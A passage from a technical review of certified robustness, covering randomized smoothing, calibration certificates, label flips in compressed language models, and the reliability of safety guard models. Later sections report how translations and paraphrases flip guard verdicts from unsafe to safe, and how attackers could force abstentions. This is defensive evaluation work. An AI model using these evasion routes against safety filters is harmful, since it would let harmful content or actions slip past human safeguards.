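These bounds are loose because they use only the average. An average of 0.55 could mean that every noisy copy scores 0.55, or that 55% of them score 1 and the rest score 0. The bound has to hold in the second case too, so with σ = 0.5 it guarantees a confidence above ½ only within a radius of 0.06. Kumar and colleagues point out that if every copy scored 0.55, no perturbation of any size could lower the average.

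Their method therefore records how the scores are distributed. Choose some confidence levels t₁ < t₂ < … and let pⱼ be the share of noisy copies that score at least tⱼ. A perturbation can't reduce this share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − ε/σ), by the same argument as for votes. Adding up the contribution of each level, with t₀ = 0, gives

smoothed confidence ≥ Σ (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) × Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − ε/σ)

For example, suppose 80% of the copies score 0.95 and 20% score 0.70, so the average is again 0.9. The table gives the lowest confidence each method allows at σ = 0.5, first using the true shares and then correcting for estimating them from 100,000 copies.

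| Budget | Average, exact | Distribution, exact | Average, sampled | Distribution, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

At a budget of 0.5, the distribution would guarantee that the article still meets the 0.8 threshold if we knew the shares exactly, but estimating them from 100,000 samples is not enough for that guarantee. Sampling can never show that all copies score at least 0.70, only that at least 99.4% do, so the bound has to allow for an adversary that pushes the image towards the remaining 0.6%.

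Kumar and colleagues certified substantially more images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the distribution than with the average. They also bounded the average probability margin of the predicted class. If this margin stays above zero, the label can't flip, so one calculation can guarantee both the label and a minimum margin.

### Certifying calibration

A certified confidence of at least 0.8 does not guarantee that 80% of such predictions are correct, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limitation. An attacker can worsen the match between confidence and accuracy without changing any predicted labels, and the paper bounds how much worse it can get when the attacker perturbs every input in a data set.

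Their method starts from predictions whose labels are already certified at the chosen budget, so an attacker can't change which of them are correct. Soft smoothing then gives a lower and an upper limit for each confidence. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Its worst case has a simple formula, in which the confidence of every correct answer is at its lower limit and that of every wrong answer is at its upper limit.

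Expected calibration error is harder to bound because it sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. Suppose ten predictions each have a confidence of 0.9 and nine are correct, so the calibration is perfect. With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.25, an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.78 and 0.96. Lowering all ten to 0.78 gives a calibration error of 0.12. Lowering the nine correct ones to 0.78 and raising the wrong one to 0.96 puts them in separate bins, which gives an error of 0.29. This second attack raises the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.135.

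In larger data sets, correct and wrong answers can end up in the same bin, where their errors partly cancel, so the confidences that maximize the Brier score may not maximize the calibration error. Emde and colleagues therefore search over the bin assignments and the confidences together. The search may not reach the maximum, so the result isn't strictly a certificate, and they call it an *approximate* certified calibration error. The search did find larger errors than the two simpler methods they compared it with.

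The results show how much weaker the guarantee for scores is. Among their most accurate CIFAR-10 models at each budget:

| L2 budget | Correct label certified | Calibration error, standard adversarial training | Calibration error, best new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

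The new training adds images perturbed to harm calibration. It helped at larger budgets on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.5, more than half the test images still had a certified correct label, but the confidences could be wrong by 41 percentage points on average, so a component with a 0.8 threshold could not rely on them.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) work with medical image classifiers and use no noisy copies. They use the gradient of each confidence at the unperturbed image to estimate how far that confidence can move, then add this estimate to the measured calibration error of each bin and an allowance for sampling error. At an L2 budget of 0.1, the resulting bound held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test data resembled the calibration data, and in fewer when they didn't.

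The bound fails in up to 10% of bins, which a proven bound would not do. The gradient describes only tiny changes, and the allowance for sampling error doesn't cover the loss of accuracy when an attack flips labels. The bounds were also loose, differing from the actual calibration error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 for two of the networks. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and the bound is better read as a cautious estimate than a certificate.

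### The limits of smoothing

Even a correctly computed smoothing certificate can be wrong, because it depends on random samples. With the usual setting, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten errors.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compared methods on handwritten digits, and none certified anything at a radius of 1.0 with this σ. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate without an attack at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

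Earlier methods had to train their classifiers on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include any. A newer approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the image reaches an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs.

The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. If all 150,528 values in an image change equally, an L2 radius of 0.64 allows each to change by less than half a step out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius allows about three steps. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows eight steps at any image size, so Gaussian smoothing is a poor choice for certifying large images under L∞.

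An adversary can also prevent the downstream component from receiving a label, without flipping a certified one. To save time, a deployed system may use only 100 copies to choose a label and abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues found that the system abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images, and they warn that an attacker could deliberately cause abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie.

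A certificate against input perturbations doesn't cover changes to the model. If quantization changes the label on a fraction q of the noisy copies, the candidate's vote share can fall by as much as q. With q = 0.03, a guaranteed share of 0.9 drops to 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.56. An engineer would have to measure q on noisy copies, since flip rates on clean inputs may be lower.

### The cost of a guarantee

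The main obstacle to using smoothing is the computing time it requires. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for a set of 50,000 at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues' best classifier had a certified correct label for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5.

Recent work tries to reduce this computation, sometimes by weakening the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the count of votes with a test that needs less computation, such as whether the confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on unlabelled calibration images so that at most 5% of future inputs both pass the test and have a flipped label. This guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input, as with Kalita and Singh's conformal threshold.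 It covers every perturbation within an L2 budget, which theirs does not.

The smoothing bound makes it possible to keep the rate of false approvals below 5% under attack. To do this, one version of the method requires the estimated rate without an attack to be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε/σ). With σ = 0.5, this threshold is 2.7% for an attack budget of ε = 0.14 and 0.4% for ε = 0.5. Few inputs could meet the lower threshold, which helps explain why the method works best at small radii.

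The table gives their ImageNet results at a radius of 0.14. A pass is one run of the network.

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Each input | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | Average over inputs | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | Average over inputs | 72.4% | 829 |

Of the 51 passes, 50 are used to choose the label by vote. The reduction in passes is large, but a 5% limit over all inputs allows up to 9% of certified inputs to flip. This may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not for a guard model whose attackers look for those inputs.

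*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, it gives a certified accuracy of 76.1% at a radius of 3.0, while the best earlier method in its comparison reaches 29.2%. The paper's method calculates the effect of the noise with a linear approximation of the network instead of fully sampling it. Unless the proof bounds the error of the approximation, the method's figures are estimates and shouldn't be compared directly with sampled certificates.

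### Verifying guard models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that text is harder to certify because Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote over the results. This suits certificates against a limited number of word changes, but not against a complete rewording.

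In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) work with the numbers a model computes from a text instead of the text itself. They trained three guard models, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text. Each model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its representation. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. Kezins and colleagues collected the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew the smallest box around them along suitably rotated axes, and checked whether every point in the box scores above the model's threshold.

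This last step is exact and fast. If wᵢ is the weight of coordinate i, b is a constant, and the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

lowest sum in the box = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

For example, take weights of 2 and −1, b = 0, and a box from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 1.5 on the second. The lowest sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, so every point in the box has a probability above a threshold of 0.5. If the box reached 2.5 on the second axis, the lowest probability would be 0.38, and some points in the box would fall below the threshold.

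All three models failed, and they failed again when several smaller boxes replaced the single one. Kezins and colleagues describe these failures as proof of safety holes. Because a box can fail at a corner that no real text produces, they also checked the toxic texts they had used to build the boxes. Some of these scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold, so the holes are real. However, the single box was certain to fail because it contained those texts, and running the models on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same problem.

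A second version fits bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculates the share of their probability that lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100% but reduced its accuracy on 200 test texts from 90% to 70.5%. The shares describe the fitted distributions, not real texts. Llama's classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in the test, although its share was only 80%.

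Even if a box had passed, it would have guaranteed little about new text. For Llama, a box that Kezins and colleagues built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the representations of 100 other toxic texts. They can't translate a point in the box back into words, and their texts covered only one kind of harm, toxicity. Most importantly, the method verifies only the final layer. It doesn't bound how far a changed word or a paraphrase can move the representation, so it can't certify that a small edit to a harmful message leaves the label at "unsafe" or keeps the score above the threshold.

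## Predicting the number of changed labels from an average divergence

Few reports on compressed language models include a certificate, and many don't include a flip rate either. They usually give the KL divergence between the original and the compressed model, averaged over some test text, and readers have to guess how many outputs changed. A language model is a classifier for this purpose. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and its hard label is the most probable next token. In an October 2026 preprint, Felicio tested whether an average divergence predicts how many of these labels flip. Average total variation predicts this well, but average KL does so only if we already know how the two averages are related for that model and text.

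### 802 altered models

Felicio altered 19 open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in nine ways. Three methods round the weights to fewer bits, three set some weights to zero, and the other three delete layers, add random noise to the weights, or round the intermediate results that a model stores as it reads. This gave 802 pairs of an altered copy and a text collection. The five collections were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), English exam questions, a mixture of mathematics and translated Portuguese exam questions, model-written continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and real Wikipedia text.

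Felicio fixed the text in advance, so both models predicted each next word from the same preceding words. The original model wrote this text, except in the collection of real Wikipedia text. If each model had written its own, one changed word would have led to different sentences, and the later predictions would not have been comparable. This method measures how often a single predicted word changes, but not how changes accumulate when a compressed model writes freely.

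The 802 results are not independent, because all copies of one model tested on one collection start from the same margins. Felicio treats the 54 pairs of model and collection as the independent units.

### Total variation and the square root of KL

The flip rate was almost equal to the average total variation. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4.2% of labels flipped, and the true figure would usually be between 3.6% and 5.2%. The ratio was somewhat higher for text that is hard to predict, with a median of 1.21 on real Wikipedia text and 1.00 on the mathematics problems.

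KL grows with the square of a small change, so the flip rate should be roughly proportional to its square root:

flip rate ≈ κ × √(average KL)

The assumed exponent of ½ was approximately right. When Felicio fitted the exponent instead, its average for each of the five collections ranged from 0.48 to 0.53. But κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, so an average KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of labels flipped. Some of this variation is between models, but changing only the text also changed κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

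For a given model and text, κ is nearly constant, and the nine kinds of alteration follow almost the same curve. Deleting layers deviated most, producing about 5.5% fewer flips than the curve predicted. Someone who has counted the flips for one compressed copy of a model can therefore use the KL divergence of another copy to estimate its flips on the same text.

The square root also means that when KL falls, the flip rate falls by a smaller proportion. Google has released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Felicio found that their KL was 29% to 57% of the KL from rounding the ordinary models, while their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high.

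The relation holds for average KL between about 0.001 and 0.25, which includes most 4-bit models. Above that range, it increasingly underestimates the number of flips. At 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of labels flipped and the relation did not hold at all.

### Why averaging KL loses information

The value of κ depends mainly on how evenly the divergence is spread over the text. Take two inputs to a two-class classifier, each with a probability of 0.53 for its top class. One perturbation changes both inputs equally, and another changes only the first:

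| | Even perturbation | Concentrated perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.53 to 0.46 | 0.53 to 0.43 |
| Second input | 0.53 to 0.46 | 0.53 to 0.53 |
| Average KL | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average total variation | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Labels that flip | 2 | 1 |

The two perturbations have the same average KL to three decimal places, although one flips twice as many labels as the other. A shift of 10 percentage points contributes about twice as much KL as a shift of 7 points, so one large shift can add as much to the average as two smaller ones. Taking the square root of the average can't recover the difference in the number of flipped labels.

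Felicio separates this effect from the others with an exact identity:

flip rate/√(average KL) = (flip rate/average TV) × (average TV/average √KL) × (average √KL/√(average KL))

Here TV is total variation, and "average √KL" means we take the square root at each position before averaging. The last factor is 1 if every position has the same KL, and falls as the KL becomes concentrated on fewer positions. If a fraction f of positions share all the KL equally, the factor is √f. In the example, it is 1 for the even perturbation and 0.71 for the concentrated one.

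On the mathematics problems, the last factor was 0.38, the value we would get if 14% of the words shared all the KL equally. Most words in a worked solution are nearly certain, so compression hardly changes their probabilities. On real Wikipedia text, where many more words are uncertain, the factor was 0.75. The middle factor barely varied, from 0.44 to 0.51. Multiplying typical values of all three factors gives a conversion of about 0.18 for the mathematics problems and 0.44 for Wikipedia text. At an average KL of 0.04, the predicted share of flipped labels is 3.6% for the mathematics problems and 8.7% for Wikipedia text.

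The last factor accounts for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion. Averaging the Hellinger distance, or the square root of KL at each position, would avoid the problem, but reports rarely include either average.

### Comparing two reports

A buyer may only want to know which of two compressed models changes fewer labels. Felicio took all pairs of results whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with the smaller divergence was the one with more flips:

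| The two results come from | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Using KL to compare models from different reports is still better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. But a buyer who does this would pick the wrong model about eight times as often as one who uses total variation. Within one leaderboard that tests every compressed copy of a model on the same text, KL ranks the copies correctly almost every time.

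Counting the flips directly is better for anyone who can run both models, since it takes no more computation than measuring a divergence. Even a perfect estimate of the flip rate doesn't show how the flips affect accuracy. Felicio compared two methods of setting weights to zero in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 33.3 percentage points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other.

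### Why flips and total variation are nearly equal

The total-variation lemma doesn't imply a ratio near 1. With two classes, the ratio would be 0 if the probability of every input's top class fell from 0.99 to 0.60, and 100 if it fell from 0.505 to 0.495. Both cases satisfy the lemma. The upper limit that follows from the lemma grows roughly with the square root of total variation, while the flips that Felicio counted grew in proportion to total variation.

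An idealized two-class case could explain a ratio of 1. Suppose logit margins are spread evenly with density ρ, and a perturbation changes each margin by a small amount s, upwards as often as downwards. By the margin-density formula, the flip rate is ρs/2. Total variation for one input is s times the slope of the top probability as a function of the margin. The top probability rises from ½ towards 1 as the margin grows from zero, so its slope integrates to ½ over all margins. Multiplying by s and the density ρ gives an average total variation of ρs/2, which equals the flip rate.

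Real language models differ from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which reduces total variation without reducing flips. On its own, this would raise the ratio by a factor of 1.04 to 4.48, depending on the model and text. Words outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips. The top two accounted for 32% to 84% of total variation. The two effects nearly cancel because, when a model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, there are both more small margins and more words with appreciable probability.

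To test whether this cancellation is specific to compression, Felicio took the original models' probabilities and calculated the effect of adding independent Gaussian noise of the same spread to every logit. The resulting ratios differed from the measured ones by 4.2% on average. The near equality therefore seems to come from the probabilities that language models produce, combined with perturbations that act like noise without a preferred direction. It is an empirical regularity and might not hold for a perturbation with a different pattern.

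This result is easy to confuse with an exact identity: total variation is the smallest possible probability that two random draws, one from each distribution, differ. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts words for a larger one to check, uses this identity when it samples words. The identity does not apply to label flips, because the hard label is always the most probable word rather than a random draw.

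### Predictions that failed

Felicio wrote down five predictions before testing eight of the models on a new kind of text, solutions to Python programming tasks:

| Prediction for each model | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| The exponent on KL is between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Average TV divided by average √KL is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
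| The concentration of KL predicts κ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration is within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The second prediction was easy to pass because it allowed a wide range. The measured medians, from 0.98 to 1.05, are better evidence than the pass. The last prediction was unusually strict, and only 38% of the original pairs of model and text would have passed it. But some deviations reached 43%, so Felicio's strict limit was not the only reason for the failure.

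The largest typical deviations came from two methods that set half the weights to zero. These methods spread the divergence more evenly over the code than the others, so they caused more flips than their KL predicted. Using total variation instead of KL reduced the median deviation from 7.5% to 2.7%, though Felicio chose this comparison after seeing the results.

A second registered test used three new models and four text collections. Most of the earlier results came from simulated compression, but this test included models that run on real low-precision software. The ratio of flips to total variation was within the earlier range for 37 of the 38 models that were released in compressed form or ran on low-precision software. Some of the stricter predictions failed on code, where the median ratio for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99.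 Another model narrowly missed the same minimum.

Felicio also used the ratio from one text collection to predict flips on another. The median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% for total variation and 34% to 53% for KL. One of the three models exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation. Errors of this size are tolerable for a rough estimate but could easily reverse a close comparison.

### Ties between rounded logits

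Exact ties between bf16 logits can distort all these ratios. In Felicio's study, the logits could differ only in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Even the smallest real change can flip a tied label, so the flip rate doesn't shrink in proportion to the divergence.

Suppose that 1% of word choices are tied, that a very mild compression flips half of them, and that the average total variation is 0.001. The ties alone give a flip rate of 0.5%, or five flips per unit of total variation. Felicio found that ties caused most of the flips at the smallest perturbations. Computing only the last layer in 32-bit precision removes most of the ties, and Felicio did this for 42 of the 54 pairs and for both registered tests. The correction hardly changed the average exponents, which suggests that rounding doesn't cause the square-root relation.

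### What compression does to margins

The conversions above assume that a change is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. Other researchers have proposed different accounts of what rounding does to margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), as Khan and Tiwari describe their work, propose that it shrinks them roughly linearly:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

with c usually below 1, and they use the fitted line to predict flip rates for 16 language models. Shrinkage can't flip a label by itself. If b is zero and c is 0.5, every margin halves and every top class stays on top. Flips require a negative b, or noise around the line.

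Khan and Tiwari fitted the same kind of line to Laya, the decision model that they compressed, on 1,494 synthetic questions. They measured the lead of Laya's original choice over its best competitor, before and after compression, so a negative value afterwards is a flip. They fitted the line on half the questions and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half:

| Change to Laya | Slope c | Offset b | Noise around the line | Flips | Predicted flips |
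|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Deleting the top 4 layers | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Deleting the top 8 layers | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

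For rounding, the slope stays close to 1, so there is almost no shrinkage, but the margins shift down and the noise grows as the number of bits falls. Part of the downward shift may come from how the margins were measured. With several options, even noise that has no preferred direction tends to lower the lead over the best competitor, because whichever competitor gains most becomes the new best one. Storing probabilities to four decimal places also limits a recorded margin to about 9.2, so a margin already at this limit could be recorded as falling but not as rising.

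*QuantiBias* (2026), which studies how quantization affects bias in language models, derives that the spread of the margin noise should double with each bit removed. In Khan and Tiwari's results, the spread grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 per bit from 6 bits down to 3, close to the predicted doubling.

A third account has only noise. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score a language model's responses so that software can choose the better one. The margin m is the difference between the scores of two responses, and a flip means that the quantized model prefers the other response. If quantization adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the margin, then

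probability of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ)

A comparison with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips only 2.3% of the time. Of the observed flips, 89% to 100% had margins below 2σ. The share of comparisons with margins below 2σ was 24.9% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 7.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, which helps explain why quantization flipped more of the small model's choices.

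The Gaussian formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, typically by 20% to 45%. Shewale and colleagues don't explain the excess. For language models that they prompted to judge which of two responses was better, the formula sometimes predicted too few flips. In the worst case, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. Some of those flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where Gaussian noise almost never causes flips. They also found that some quantization methods shrink margins, but including the shrinkage didn't improve their predictions of flips.

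*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a closer fit for two language models that fill in words in parallel instead of one at a time. Among choices with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected when noise has no preferred direction. A Gaussian curve matched the flip rates across margins with average errors of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. However, this study fitted σ to the flips, while Shewale and colleagues estimated it from the scores.

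Felicio's even split between rising and falling margins also favours noise over shrinkage as the explanation for changes in small margins, where most flips occur. But results from one encoder can't refute a claim about 16 language models, and the results from reward models suggest that the answer depends on the quantization method. The accounts differ most on what happens to large margins, which affects the scores more than the labels.

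They all imply that flips should be concentrated among uncertain inputs, and the measurements agree. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's comparison, the smaller Clef model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. These questions accounted for every flip from one 8-bit build and 86% of the flips from the noisiest 4-bit build. The 4-bit build still changed the label on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident, so a flip at high confidence is very unlikely but possible.

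### When only one model's scale changes

The layer deletions in Khan and Tiwari's table are a clear example of total variation failing to predict label flips. Removing Laya's top eight layers shrank its margins to about a ninth of their original size but changed only 2.4% of its labels. The probabilities changed a lot, but their order mostly stayed the same.

They divided the flip rate by the average total variation, as Felicio did. On the kinds of questions Laya was trained for, the median ratio was 0.92 for rounding, close to the result for language models, and 0.07 for deleting layers. For deleted layers, an engineer who used total variation to estimate the flip rate would have overestimated the number of changed labels about fourteenfold.

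In Felicio's calculations with different temperatures, both models' logits were divided by the same number, from 0.25 to 2, and the median ratio stayed between 1.01 and 1.11. Those calculations don't cover deleting layers from Laya, which changed the scale of only one of the two models. With six layers deleted, dividing the shortened model's logits by a fitted temperature of about 0.24 lowered its calibration error from 39.2% to 2.8% without changing any labels.

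Not every deletion has this effect. The layer-removal results for Felicio's language models stayed close to the common KL curve, although there were only 24 of them. Khan and Tiwari also deleted six layers from a model built on a different encoder, and 21.4% of its labels flipped, compared with 3.7% for Laya on the same questions.

The conversion also failed for rounding when the questions were unfamiliar. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, the ratio rose to 1.83, although Khan and Tiwari had predicted it would be below 0.6. A likely reason is that 59% of these questions had a logit margin below 1, compared with 4% of the familiar ones, so the same movement in probability caused more flips. Khan and Tiwari didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits Felicio's finding that a concentration of small margins raises the ratio.

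### Why the conversion doesn't apply to attacks

All of these conversions come from changes to the model. Changes to the input can move margins in a consistent direction even when nobody intends it. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions for models that read both images and text, and found that the new margin was roughly a × old margin + b. Suppose a positive margin means "yes", a is 0.8 and b is −0.4. Every "yes" with a margin below 0.5 then becomes "no" and every "no" stays "no", so a formula that assumes equal movement in both directions would be wrong.

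At equal KL, the compression methods in Felicio's study moved the gap between the top two words 0.92 to 1.01 times as far as random noise did. An adversary instead searches for the direction that closes this gap fastest, so the same KL can produce many more flips. The adversary can also skip inputs that are hard to flip.

The ratio of flips to total variation depends on when the attack stops. Suppose a two-class classifier gives each input's top class a probability of 0.6, and an attack flips every label. If the attack stops as soon as the label flips, the total variation is about 0.1 per input, or about ten flips per unit of total variation. If it continues until the original class has a probability of 0.01, the total variation is 0.59 per input and the ratio falls to 1.7.

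The total-variation lemma still applies because it makes no assumption about direction, but it gives only an upper limit on the flip rate. To find the flip rate under attack, an evaluator has to run an attack and count the labels that change.

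## Effects on components that act on the label

A filter that uses only the hard label treats a message with a score of 0.51 the same as one with a score of 0.99, so a perturbation can affect it only by flipping labels. The flip rate counts all flips equally, but for most filters some flips are far more harmful than others.

### The cost of a flip

Write c(t, a) for the cost of returning label a when the true class is t. If a perturbation changes the label from a to b, the cost changes by c(t, b) − c(t, a). Adding this up over all types of flip gives

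change in expected cost = Σ (frequency of the flip type) × [c(t, b) − c(t, a)]

where a flip type is a combination of true class, old label and new label. A guard model has four of these. Suppose that letting a harmful message through costs 100, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing:

| True class | Flip | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe to safe | +100 |
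| Harmful | Safe to unsafe | −100 |
| Harmless | Safe to unsafe | +1 |
| Harmless | Unsafe to safe | −1 |

Suppose two guards each flip 200 of 10,000 verdicts, a flip rate of 2%. The first flips 200 harmful messages from unsafe to safe, which adds 20,000 units of harm at 100 per message. The second flips 200 harmless messages from safe to unsafe, which adds 200 units at 1 per message. The first guard's flips therefore do 100 times as much harm at the same flip rate.

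Whether a flip does harm depends on the input's true class as well as the flip's direction. If the first guard's 200 messages had been harmless, the same flips would have corrected 200 errors. An evaluator therefore needs to know the true class of only the inputs that flipped, which means checking 200 messages by hand instead of 10,000.

### Agent guards and translated requests

An AI agent calls tools to carry out tasks such as sending an email or making a payment, and some developers run a guard model before each call to decide whether to allow it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe. They translated only the user's instruction and left the proposed action unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same. They also measured how many verdicts flipped under a placebo that changed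 only the spacing.

The table compares two of the guards, with results averaged over German and French. Both had similar flip rates, but the larger one mostly blocked more benign steps and the smaller one mostly missed more attacks.

| Change under translation | Nemotron 3.5 (30B) | Nemotron Nano (9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate above placebo | +1.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Benign steps blocked | +2.4 points | −1.0 points |
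| Attacks missed | +0.3 points | +3.8 points |

Per language, translation led the larger guard to block about 21 more benign steps and miss one more attack, while the smaller guard blocked 8 fewer benign steps and missed 13 more attacks. Translation did more damage to the larger guard if both kinds of error are equally harmful, but more to the smaller one if a missed attack is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked step.

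That break-even point depends on how common attacks are. They make up 29% of the steps in this benchmark, far more than most users would see. If one step in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would have to be about 960 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked step for the smaller guard to be the worse choice.

Of the 19 guards, only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a significant loss of recall (the share of attacks caught). The open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more benign steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency rather than a threshold because some small guards also did so. Rarer languages caused more flips. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average flip rate above placebo rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. No general-purpose guard's flip rate rose by more than 1.4 points under any of six rewordings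 of the English instruction.

A high flip rate didn't always mean worse verdicts. ShieldAgent, a model trained specifically to judge agents' actions, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, more than any other guard in any language. But translation lowered its false-alarm rate by 4 to 8 points and barely changed its recall, so its verdicts improved overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the test, never flipped, but it also gave identical verdicts when the request was missing. A guard that doesn't use the request could not tell a payment the user asked for from one an attacker inserted.

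The benchmark contains only 58 different instructions, and a few of them account for most of the flips. One Turkish translation caused a guard called TS-Guard to block 92% of steps instead of 12%. The averages could therefore be quite different with another set of instructions.

### Paraphrases and the initial score

Pinneri and Louizos sorted responses into bands by their original safety score before testing paraphrases of them. A score below 0.5 means "unsafe". The table shows the percentage of responses in each band for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label.

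| Guard model | Unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Middle | Safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

We would expect many flips in the middle band, where the margin is small. Flips from the unsafe band are more worrying because they go in the more harmful direction, from unsafe to safe, and because they are large. A response with a score of 0.25 or less can only reach 0.5 if its logit gap changes by at least log 3, or about 1.1, so these responses did not start close to the boundary. A developer who sends borderline scores to a human reviewer won't catch a response whose score jumps from 0.21 to 0.90, as one did in this study, because neither score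 is borderline.

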